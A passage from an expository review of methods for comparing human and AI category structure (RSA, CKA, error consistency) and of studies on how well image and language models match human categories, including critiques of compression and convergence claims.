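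Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a for such comparisons. It compares every two distances in a table. The score is the number of comparisons that the two systems order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of comparisons. In the eight-item example, a perfect model scores 0.59 rather than 1 because people's own distances contain ties. The model without pairs scores 0.51 and the one with the wrong pairs scores 0.47. These drops are proportionally larger than with Spearman's correlation, but the broad groups still account for most of the score.

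Researchers should report agreement separately at two levels: distances between broad groups and distances within them. For the within-group level, averaging a score from each group is safer than pooling all the distances, because one group may be much more spread out than another. Each level also needs its own noise ceiling, because people may agree that dogs differ from cars but disagree about which breeds are alike.

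*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* shows how to test whether similarity judgments agree beyond broad categories. In the study, 16 people arranged pictures by similarity, and their distance tables agreed significantly in all but two of the 120 pairs of people. Shared broad categories alone could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the comparison within categories. People still agreed on the similarities within most of them.

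### Kernel alignment, reweighting and error consistency

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular alternative to RSA for comparing networks. It starts with a table of similarities for each system, usually the products of the items' representations, and shifts the values so that every row and column averages zero. With K and L as the two shifted tables,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

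CKA sums over all entries in the tables and uses the values themselves instead of ranks, so the largest differences count for even more. If the distances in the eight-item example are straight-line distances between points, the CKA between people and each faulty model is above 0.999. Within a single group of four, it falls to 0.73 for the model without pairs and 0.29 for the one with the wrong pairs.

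*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) describes the same problem in real image networks. When the pictures cover many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two networks share those categories. Testing the networks on dog breeds alone revealed disagreements that the broader set had hidden.

CKA can also be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to categories. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the usual version can reach its maximum on unrelated random data, depending on the ratio of items to features. A debiased version corrects for this. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features, which adds no information, can bring CKA close to zero for two networks that compute the same function.

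Other researchers first adjust the model's representations to fit human choices. In linear reweighting, they stretch, shrink and mix the dimensions until the distances predict those choices as well as possible. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which most image models matched people poorly at first but much better after such an adjustment. The adjustment can amplify a distinction that is present in the model but contributes little to its original distances, so a good score doesn't show that the distinction had much weight before the adjustment.

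Reweighting can also produce a spurious match. In the eight-item example, no item's position is a linear combination of the others', so a linear transformation can make either faulty model's distances match people's exactly. Researchers therefore have to test the adjusted model on new items, where the transformation helps only if it captures a distinction that the model represents consistently.

Even testing on new items doesn't always identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 image models to 4.5 million THINGS choices. They then had each model generate artificial answers that varied as much as people's do, refitted all 20 models to those answers and checked which predicted them best. The model that had produced the answers came first less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of triplets. Chance would be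 5 percent, so the method is informative, but a narrow lead is weak evidence that one model is closer to people than another. In earlier studies, CKA identified the source network without any fitting, but those tests used noise-free data, so they don't show how well CKA would do with human choices.

Error consistency compares two systems' answers rather than their representations. It measures how much their errors fall on the same items, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. Two systems that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of items by chance. A related measure, misclassification agreement, counts how often two systems give the same wrong answer on the items they both get wrong.

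Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that these measures reveal little on clear pictures, because there are few errors to compare, or on badly distorted ones, because people guess and stop agreeing with one another. They therefore group distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy, and use the agreement between people as the ceiling. Error consistency cannot detect differences finer than the labels. The pictures in their study have 16 possible labels, so two systems can agree on every answer and still differ completely in how they divide the pictures within each label.

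### Criticisms of RSA

The eight-item example assumed that the distances reflect the categories of interest. A more general objection is that two systems can have similar distances for different reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one image network on ordinary photographs in ten classes and others on the same photographs with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. The networks trained with the added pixel relied entirely on it, classifying perfectly when it was present and performing near chance when it was absent.

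In one version, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that classes the ordinary network represented as similar had pixels close together. On pictures with the pixels, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the pixel network was almost as high as the score between two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's distances between classes. When the pixels were missing, the score was low for all the pixel networks.

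Dujmović and colleagues got a similar result when they placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories instead of measured distances. The pixels for animate things were near the bottom of the picture and those for inanimate things near the top, with finer categories close together within those areas. The network matched activity in the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. An irrelevant property could also line up with a network's distances by accident, because many properties of real categories follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, color and texture more than either resembles an airplane, so a model that uses only one of these properties may still get the broad order of distances right.

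RSA's developers don't dispute that different systems can have the same distances. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* describes the distance table as a summary that deliberately ignores the roles of individual neurons, so that researchers can compare brains with models whose units don't correspond to neurons. Another reply is that representing things just means having the right relations among them, so two systems with the same distances represent the items alike. Dujmović and colleagues answer that even on this view the result depends on which items are tested, because two systems can agree on one set and disagree on another.

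The force of the objection depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA cannot establish that a network recognizes objects by the same mechanism as the brain. Researchers comparing granularity make a weaker claim, since two systems could divide things alike by different mechanisms. They still need items that separate the properties a model might use, such as images of dogs on snow to test whether it relies on the background. Dujmović and colleagues still recommend using RSA to test specific hypotheses. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they urge researchers to manipulate images deliberately instead of relying on whatever a collection contains. Reporting scores separately for each category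 level also helps, but properties such as color and shape can still vary together within a group.

A low score can be just as misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives the example of four artificial neurons that each respond most strongly to a different direction around a circle, with the preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferences by an angle φ loses no information, because a later stage can still recover every direction exactly. But the similarity between two directions at right angles is sin φ · cos φ. At φ = 0 this is zero, so north is as dissimilar to east as it is to south. At φ = 45 degrees it rises to one half, while the similarity between north and south is still zero. The two arrangements would therefore look different under RSA, although they support the same tasks equally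 well unless particular directions have a special role.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare many small networks, each trained to report two properties of its input. The similarity score for two networks should have depended on how many properties both were trained to report, but the networks' bias towards properties that are simple to compute distorted the scores. A low score between a model and people may therefore mean that the model lacks a distinction people make, or only that it represents the distinction more weakly. Probes and interventions can help tell which is the case.

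## How well image models match human categories

Image classifiers have matched or exceeded human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. High accuracy shows that a model usually assigns images to their labeled classes, but not whether it places related classes near one another, such as beagles nearer to cats than to teapots, or whether it captures the differences people notice between two beagles. Models that match people well at one of these levels often match them badly at another.

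### Agreement at three levels

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) tested each level of abstraction separately. Its 473 participants saw three ImageNet photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. The photographs came from three different categories in the coarse sets, two in the class-boundary sets, and one in the fine sets. Five people judged each set. A model's choice is the photograph left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations, and it matches people when the majority chose the same photograph. Random guessing would match the majority a third of the time.

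The table gives the percentage of matches for five models, before and after extra training that Muttenthaler and colleagues based on human judgments.

| Model and its original training | Coarse, before and after | Fine, before and after | Class boundary, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35 → 69 | 41 → 60 | 94 → 94 |
| CapPa, writing captions | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
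| SigLIP, matching pictures with text | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| DINOv1, pictures without labels | 52 → 66 | 63 → 63 | 90 → 94 |
| DINOv2, more pictures without labels | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
| One person against the majority of the others | 62 | 66 | 89 |

Before the extra training, the network trained on ImageNet labels was the best of the five at class boundaries and the worst on the coarse sets, where it scored barely above chance. It did poorly on the coarse sets because the penalty in training is the same whether a classifier mistakes a beagle for a poodle or for a teapot, so nothing rewards it for representing dog breeds as similar. Its high score at class boundaries is less impressive than it looks because the test used ImageNet's own classes, which the network had already learned to separate.

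The human scores measure how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. A model can score higher without extracting more information from the images than people do, because a majority's choice is less erratic than an individual's.

In the fine sets, all three photographs could show the same breed of dog, so people may have chosen by pose or background. These scores therefore measure how well people and models agree on similarity within a category, and don't establish that they divide the category into the same smaller kinds.

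Muttenthaler and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that handles both text and images, the same questions. It matched the majority answer on 61 percent of the coarse sets, 61 percent of the fine sets and 90 percent of the class-boundary sets. On the coarse and class-boundary sets, it agreed with the majority about as often as one person does.

### Training human judgments into a model

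The extra training started from a teacher model, a large version of SigLIP. This model initially matched 44 percent of the human choices in THINGS, the collection of odd-one-out judgments on 1,854 objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues raised that to 62 percent, against a ceiling of about 67 percent, by fitting a linear reweighting of the model's representations to those choices. They fitted it to estimated probabilities rather than single answers so that the teacher's predictions would be uncertain where people disagree.

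They then used the adjusted teacher to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters and drew ten million sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher gave a probability to each of the three ways of pairing two photographs. The other models, the students, learned to reproduce these probabilities by minimizing

D = Σ p_i · log₂(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for pairing i and q_i is the student's. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the three pairings and the student assigns a third to each, D is 0.66 bits. D is zero only when their probabilities are identical. Training also penalized large changes to each student's original parameters.

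After this training, the models were much more alike, and all of them scored above the human figures on the coarse and class-boundary sets. Their uncertainty also became more like people's. On the coarse sets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

Human data accounted for only part of the improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a control in which the students copied the teacher as it was before being adjusted to human choices. The control raised ViT-L's coarse score from 35 to 58 percent, and the human data raised it further to 69. On the fine sets, the control raised the same network from 41 to 57 percent, and the human data added only two points. DINOv2 got worse at both levels in the control but improved at both with the human data. Human judgments therefore helped most with broad categories, while the classifiers trained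 on ImageNet labels got most of their fine-grained gain from copying a stronger model.

SigLIP already represented the broad distinctions people make, but with little weight. When Muttenthaler and colleagues reweighted its representations to fit the THINGS choices, without changing its parameters, its coarse score on the new pictures rose from 47 to 68 percent, the same as after the full training. The same reweighting raised the score of ViT-L, the ImageNet classifier, only from 35 to 42 percent, which suggests that ViT-L mostly lacked these distinctions in a form that a linear adjustment could recover.

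The retraining also removed some groupings that cut across human categories. A smaller classifier, ViT-B, had placed lizards near certain plants and fruits with a similar texture, color or background, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. In general, pictures from the same basic category moved closer together, those from the same broad category moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad categories moved apart.

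Moving the representations of pictures closer together could have erased differences that other tasks need. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on the representations with only one labeled picture per class, for tasks that included telling apart bird species and types of flowers. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, so most of the finer distinctions remained usable. All of the models also improved on tests of recognizing unfamiliar members of a category, where a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognize others.

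The evidence on other kinds of robustness is mixed. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The average gains on blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings and sculptures were below two points, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the gains as comparable to those from methods designed for robustness. However, one of those methods, adversarial training, scored 8.8 percent on ImageNet-A in their comparison, below the 11.3 percent for ordinary training. Their retrained SigLIP scored 37 percent, and another group's model, trained on pictures and text, scored 50 percent.

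### Eight broad classes against a thousand

If labels for 1,000 narrow classes give a network no reason to group related things, broader labels might do better. Mehta and Bonner tested this by training networks on the same million or so photographs with different numbers of classes.

Mehta and Bonner derived the broad classes from the representations of an existing network, usually AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, or CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Splitting the whole collection at the median along the first direction gave two classes, splitting it again along the second gave four, and n splits gave 2ⁿ, up to 64. With CLIP, the first direction separates natural from manufactured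 things, and the second runs from big cats to fruit on branches. A label for one of eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for one of 1,000.

The new networks started from random parameters and were trained only on the labels, not on the source network's representations. Mehta and Bonner compared them with brain activity in high-level visual areas, measured with scanners in eight people and with electrodes in two macaques. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched this activity as well as or better than the 1,000-class network. They clearly exceeded it on human similarity judgments from THINGS. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes also scored higher on these judgments than every existing model compared, including CLIP itself and the much larger DINOv3, though Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for statistical significance.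 Even networks trained on only 10,000 photographs, about one percent of the total, matched the human judgments better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

Eight classes can be enough because each contains roughly 94,000 to 221,000 varied photographs. A network must recognize a good deal about objects to put gorillas in one class and engines in another under any lighting and from any viewpoint. The labels also determine which differences between images become largest in the network's representations. A network trained on four broad classes represented them in separate regions, whereas they overlapped in AlexNet, from which they were derived. Human judgments in THINGS also place animals, food and vehicles far apart.

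The number of training classes alone doesn't determine how well a network matches high-level visual areas. Mehta and Bonner made another set of classes by applying the same cuts to the raw pixels of small versions of the photographs. Networks trained on these classes matched those areas worse than a network with random parameters did. Such classes mostly reflect brightness, contrast and the layout of colors, so a network can learn them without recognizing the objects shown. For example, a white dog on snow may share a class with a white plate on a tablecloth.

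Labels from CLIP might have passed on some of what CLIP had learned from human captions, so Mehta and Bonner also trained networks on classes from other sources. They made eight classes by hand by combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The network trained on these matched the 1,000-class network on human brain data and beat it on similarity judgments, but did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP-derived classes. They also used broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Networks trained on these beat the 1,000-class network on similarity judgments only with at least ten categories, and on brain data only with 57. Coarse labels can therefore work even when they don't come from a pretrained network, but the right number depends on where the category boundaries fall.

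Part of this result may come from the scoring method. As the eight-item example showed, RSA gives a higher score to a network that has the same broad groups as people, and one of Mehta and Bonner's own analyses suggests that this matters. When they predicted human brain responses from a linear reweighting of each network's features, the networks with eight classes only approached the 1,000-class network, and those with 32 matched it. They did not apply this test to the clear advantage on similarity judgments.

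They ruled out one simpler explanation, that coarse training just discards the weaker directions of an ordinary representation. They reduced the 1,000-class network to its strongest few directions and did the same to a coarsely trained network. When three or more directions were kept, the 1,000-class network still matched people less well. Its strongest directions are evidently not the ones that matter most to people.

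Mehta and Bonner also scored each object separately, by correlating its distances to all the other objects with the human distances. The eight-class network did better for 82 percent of objects and, on average, in all ten of the groups they examined. But this does not test the finer structure within a group. Of the 1,853 distances for a gorilla, only 204 are to other living things, and the other 89 percent are to things like engines and asparagus. A network could therefore score well without capturing which apes resemble each other. Mehta and Bonner did not separately score the distances within each group, which would test this. They acknowledge that recognizing finer kinds must require learning more than a handful of broad distinctions, and suggest teaching the broad classes first and the finer ones afterwards.

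Muttenthaler and colleagues' results are another hint that labels affect each level differently. They tested four network designs trained either on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or on Ecoset, a collection of similar size with 565 classes chosen to reflect everyday human experience. On the coarse sets, three of the four designs did better when trained on Ecoset, but at class boundaries three did better when trained on ImageNet. The photographs differed as well as the labels, and the test used ImageNet classes, so this comparison isolates the effect of labels less well than Mehta and Bonner's.

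Training labels determine which distinctions a network has to make, and partly determine which get the most weight, but a network trained on coarse labels can still represent finer distinctions. Yang and colleagues' network learned five labels made by merging ten classes, and its representations still separated the original ten.

### Images built to expose disagreement

Most natural photographs lie far from any category boundary, so people and models can agree on nearly all of them while drawing the boundary in different places. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created pictures to show such differences. They studied adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from pictures altered slightly to fool them. This training makes their answers more stable under changes too small for people to notice, and earlier work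 had found that it also brings networks closer to human vision in some ways.

Reznik and colleagues used four image classifiers and eight ImageNet classes, including lions, golden retrievers and garbage trucks. For every pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the inputs to an image generator until the two strongly favored different classes. The generator had been trained on natural photographs, so its pictures contained object-like forms, though some were hard to identify. Ten people judged each of the final 1,008 pictures by choosing between the two classes.

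People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted an individual's answer about 86 percent of the time. The four classifiers, each tested on the pictures designed to target it, predicted individual answers 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, no classifier did significantly better than chance.

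The near-chance figures result partly from the study's design. On every picture, the two targeted classifiers gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them, so exactly one of the two agreed with each response. The average across the four classifiers therefore had to be 50 percent, but the design did not determine how the agreement was divided among them. If one classifier had drawn its boundaries where people do, it would have agreed with most responses to the pictures that targeted it. When Reznik and colleagues simulated this case, the human-like classifier agreed with people about 86 percent of the time, but none of the four classifiers stood out in the actual results.

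Classifiers that the pictures did not target give a better measure of the general mismatch. The same four agreed with people 65 to 72 percent of the time on pictures made to divide the other three. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, averaged 67 percent. Two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time, so the classifiers differed from individual people more than people differed from each other. Among the 17, neither size nor ordinary accuracy nor accuracy under attack reliably predicted agreement with people.

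These figures show that adversarial training leaves much of the boundary between categories unconstrained. It controls a classifier's answers on slightly altered natural photographs, but doesn't directly control them on a picture somewhere between a lion and a garbage truck. The figures don't estimate how often the classifiers would disagree with people on everyday photographs, because every picture in the set was one that two classifiers had already labeled differently.

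The comparison between targeted and other classifiers has a precedent in work on metamers. In color science, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. A model's metamers are images that produce nearly the same internal activity in it, even though people may see them as completely different. A researcher can make one by starting from noise and adjusting it until the activity at some layer matches the activity for a photograph of a dog, for example. The model then treats the two images as the same, although people may recognize only the photograph.

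In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for many image and sound models. Metamers that matched a model's later layers were often unrecognizable to people, though adversarial training made them easier to recognize. Reznik and colleagues point out that people's ability to recognize one model's metamers closely tracked that of other models, so which inputs a model treated as the same was largely specific to that model. The category boundaries that Reznik and colleagues targeted also seem largely model-specific, since other classifiers agreed with people more often on the same pictures. Testing a model only on pictures designed to fool other models can miss the places where its own categories differ most from human ones.

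### Whether capable models converge

These differences may shrink as models improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks are converging on the same representations, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Among the 78 image models they compared, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also matched image models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

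Huh and colleagues compared image and language models by measuring the average share of an item's nearest neighbors that two models have in common. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, two models would share one or two of a picture's ten nearest neighbors on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so models that learn more tasks have less room to differ. This is plausible, but more than one representation may still work even when there are many tasks. Which representations work also depends on the tasks included. A model needs to distinguish two mushrooms only if some task treats them differently. Huh and colleagues accept that models built for narrow purposes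 may not converge. They also accept that researchers may favor models that imitate human abilities, which would make models look more human for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

Mehta and Bonner's experiment is also a problem for this part of the argument if human vision is supposed to lie at the point of convergence. Their eight-class task produced a better match with human similarity judgments than the 1,000-class task, which demands more distinctions. RSA, the measure researchers use, favors broad structure, so the result doesn't refute the argument. But it shows that a more demanding task does not always bring a network closer to people on that measure.

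Another reason is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, because they can represent more of the possible solutions. This assumes that different training objectives share a best solution. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found no sign of the expected trend in 162 image models. How much a model had in common with the others was unrelated to its number of parameters (correlation of 0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). The two studies used different measures of similarity and ability, which may explain part of the disagreement.

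A model's width and depth can inflate similarity scores, according to a 2026 reanalysis by Gröger, Wen and Brbić that Mahner and colleagues cite. The reanalysis also found that models mainly share local structure, meaning which items are close neighbors. In Petersen's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Gröger says the next challenge is to work out which local structures converge. Muttenthaler and colleagues' results suggest something similar, though they compare models with people rather than with one another. Before retraining, every model in the table matched people far more often at class boundaries than on the coarse sets.

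The remaining reason is that networks tend to find simple solutions, which would lead large models to similar ones. But these solutions may differ from the ones humans use. For example, Dujmović and colleagues' networks classified photographs by a single added pixel because that was the simplest solution. Such a shortcut fails when a network must also do tasks that need more information, so simplicity supports convergence only if the range of tasks is wide enough.

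Where would the convergence end? Huh and colleagues work this out for an idealized world, in which a network learns to tell things that occur close together in time from things paired at random. Apart from a constant, the similarity it learns between two observations a and b is

K(a, b) = log₂ [P(a|b) / P(a)]

P(a) is how often a occurs overall, and P(a|b) is how often it occurs near b. If camels are eight times as common near sand as they are overall, K is 3. Pictures and words would lead to the same similarities if observations and events in the world matched one to one.

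Suppose two kinds of mushroom grow in the same places and occur near everything, including each other, in the same proportions. The formula then gives them identical similarities to everything, so this kind of learner has no basis for separating them. People would separate them if one were poisonous, but a network could learn that difference only if its data included what happens to those who eat them. *Reality and Practice* makes a related philosophical objection. It accepts the evidence that models converge but argues that they converge on a statistic about what occurs together in the data, which does not justify calling the endpoint a Platonic reality behind appearances.

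Real observations also lose information. The caption "a dog on the grass" fits thousands of photographs that an image model can tell apart but a language model given only the caption cannot. Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions brought language and image models closer together. They suggest that two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. For an image model, that shared information excludes anything a picture doesn't show. A network trained on photographs of separate objects can't learn, for example, that people would group photo albums with children and pets as things to save from a fire.

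### What image models have in common

Mahner and colleagues also examined what the 162 models share. They gave each model the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each THINGS object, and reduced its table of similarities to 50 dimensions. A dimension is a list of numbers showing how strongly each photograph has some property, such as being food or red. They matched each dimension with its closest counterpart in every other model. A dimension's universality is the average strength of those matches, corrected for chance, so it is near 0 if the dimension appears in only one model and near 1 if it appears in all of them.

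The most universal dimension scored 0.54, well below the agreement of about 0.84 between independent runs of the analysis on a single model. The method could therefore have detected a much more widely shared dimension. The median score for a model was 0.22.

The most universal dimensions made more sense to people than the least universal ones. Online raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on a dimension and said whether they had a meaning in common, a visual appearance in common, both or neither. Raters found no pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions. They found no pattern in only 4 percent of the most universal dimensions, and a common meaning in 80 percent.

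More universal dimensions also corresponded more closely to object categories. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, 78 percent of the variation was between objects, such as dogs and chairs, while in the least universal tenth, 71 percent was between photographs of the same object. Models are therefore more alike in how they distinguish objects than in how they divide pictures of one object. Much of what is peculiar to a single model consists of splits within human categories.

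On average, removing one of these peculiar dimensions changed a model's table of similarities about as much as removing a shared one did. The peculiar dimensions may also contain useful information that people find hard to name, since a rater can miss a real pattern in 64 photographs.

Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The more universal half of each model's dimensions, used alone, predicted 42 percent of choices correctly on average, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. The dimensions that models share are therefore closer to human judgment than the rest, but their accuracy is still far below the ceiling of about 67 percent.

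Training affected universality in some comparisons. Among networks with the same design and training photographs, those trained to recognize objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks. A network trained only on faces had fewer than similar networks trained on a variety of objects. When researchers retrained nine models to match human similarity judgments, universality rose in eight of them. Neither the type of network nor the number of ImageNet classes (1,000 or about 21,000) had a significant effect.

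Mahner and colleagues caution that most of their models were suited to tasks people find useful and that their pictures showed everyday objects. The shared dimensions may therefore partly reflect what people chose to photograph and what they wanted the models to do.

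## How well language models match human categories

Language models learn from text, so they can learn groupings that no photograph shows, such as the things people would save from a fire. Researchers can study how a language model categorizes things by asking it or by measuring its internal activity, and the two methods often give different results.

### Broad categories and typicality

Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 open models on human judgments from the 1970s. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. The judgments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and come from two collections by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Shani and colleagues used each model to represent every item as a list of numbers, then grouped the lists with k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number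 of clusters and is designed to keep each point near its cluster's average. They set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories.

The match between model and human categories was scored with adjusted mutual information, which averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for identical ones. At each model's best layer, the score reached about 0.55, well above chance but far from a full match. This figure is probably a little high because the best layer was chosen using the same items. Models designed to represent text, such as the older BERT, matched people as well as or better than much larger models designed to predict the next word, such as Llama. In OLMo-7B, whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training, most of the agreement came early, with the score rising from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

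A score of 0.55 doesn't show whether the models divide things more finely or more coarsely than people do. Fixing the number of clusters hides any such difference, because a model that separated songbirds from birds of prey would have to merge two other categories to keep the number the same.

To compare typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation is to that of its category name ("robin" to "bird", for instance) and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. The table gives some results for the 552 items in Rosch's 1975 collection. An input embedding is the fixed list of numbers that a model looks up for a word before any further processing.

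| Model | Correlation, input embeddings | Correlation, layer that best matched human categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (2013, no layers) | 0.35 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, text half | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The correlations with human typicality ratings are weak, and in these models they are even weaker in the layer that best separates the categories. They were also weak when Shani and colleagues machine-translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Larger models matched the broad categories better in those four languages, though not in English. However, the typicality ratings came from Americans, so a model that had learned which birds Russians find typical could have scored badly.

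*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT, asked directly for typicality ratings, gave ratings that correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.45, the middle of the range Barsalou found, each person's ratings would correlate with the average of a large group at about 0.67. By that estimate, ChatGPT's ratings were roughly as close to the group average as one person's. Its answers evidently drew on information about typicality that distances between word representations do not show.

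### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues' main claim is that models compress their categories more than people do. They score a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X;C) + β · D

I(X;C) is the complexity of the grouping, measured as the number of bits an item's category reveals about which item it is. For n items in categories of sizes n_c, it equals log₂ n − Σ (n_c / n) · log₂ n_c. D is the distortion, the average squared distance between an item's representation and the average representation in its category. The weight β was 1, and a lower L means a more efficient grouping. Human categories had a higher L than the models' clusters at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues concluded that models favor statistical compactness, while people keep less compact categories that support flexible reasoning.

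The comparison favors the models because k-means is designed to minimize the distortion, D. Suppose a model places four words on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and people group the first with the third and the second with the fourth. K-means groups the first two together and the last two together. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, but the distortion is 0.25 for k-means and 25 for people. People would score worse even if their grouping were more useful, because it differs from the one k-means finds in the model's space.

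Human categories can do little to make up the difference through lower complexity. Ten categories have a complexity of at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when they are equal in size. If the ten human categories in Rosch's 1975 collection are of similar size, they are already near that maximum, so ten k-means clusters can be only slightly more complex. With other numbers of clusters, the result is less predetermined, but k-means still tries to minimize distortion each time, while the human categories stay fixed.

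The objective can also favor having no categories. If all items are in one cluster, the complexity is zero and L is just the total variance of the representations, which is at most 1 for representations of length 1. Ten equal categories have a complexity of 3.3 bits, so their L is higher even if they have no distortion. The 13 models that Shani and colleagues compared on a benchmark had L scores between 1.3 and 2.5, which are possible only with fewer than six equal clusters or with very uneven ones.

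An early version of the study used only input embeddings, which ignore context. The final version, published at a 2026 conference, also used the model's activity for each word in the sentence "This is a …". Human categories still had a higher L than the clusters based on this activity. But a lower, and so better, L did not mean a closer match with human categories. The clusters from input embeddings had the lowest L of all, yet the input embeddings of large models barely reflect human categories. For Qwen1.5 72B, their adjusted mutual information with the human categories was only 0.02 to 0.03.

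The final version does not control for the advantage that k-means has. A fairer test would score the human categories and the k-means clusters in a space that neither was fitted to. Until someone runs that test, the result shows only that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's space, not that models compress more than people.

Shani and colleagues also found no link between L and performance on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects (r = −0.20 across the 13 models). *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measures compression differently and finds that models closer to the optimum do better on benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the studies define information loss differently.

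### Color words

Research on color naming avoids the problem with k-means by measuring accuracy in a color space based on human vision. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) tested 39 models on the 330 standard color chips. It used the analysis that Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues had applied to human languages, which defines loss as the information about the speaker's color that a listener cannot recover. By that measure people compress very efficiently, whereas L makes them look less efficient.

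The models were given each color as three numbers or, if they could process images, as a colored square, and chose among English color terms. Many had simpler systems than English speakers do, merging colors that English separates. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, generally matched English more closely. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 approximated English well, but the larger Llama 3.3 70B did not. A few models produced systems that resembled those of small languages in the World Color Survey more than that of English, which suggests that a model that doesn't match English can still divide colors in a way that some people do.

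A model might have memorized how English speakers use color words, so Imel and Zaslavsky also tested models with invented words. They assigned these words to colors at random, showed a model a small sample of the pairs and had it name all 330 color chips. A sample of its answers in each round became the examples for the next. When people do this, their naming systems become more regular and more efficient over the rounds. The models' systems did too, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of simple and complex systems that people arrive at. The others drifted towards simple systems with coarse distinctions. All of these models are now old, and the trend with size suggests that newer ones may do better.

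### Neurons that respond to a concept

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, found close agreement with people in the much weaker Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For a concept such as "cat", they collected 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things, and tested how well each neuron alone distinguished the two sets. Neurons that passed a threshold counted as experts on the concept. They calculated the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of neurons that were experts on both by the number that were experts on at least one.

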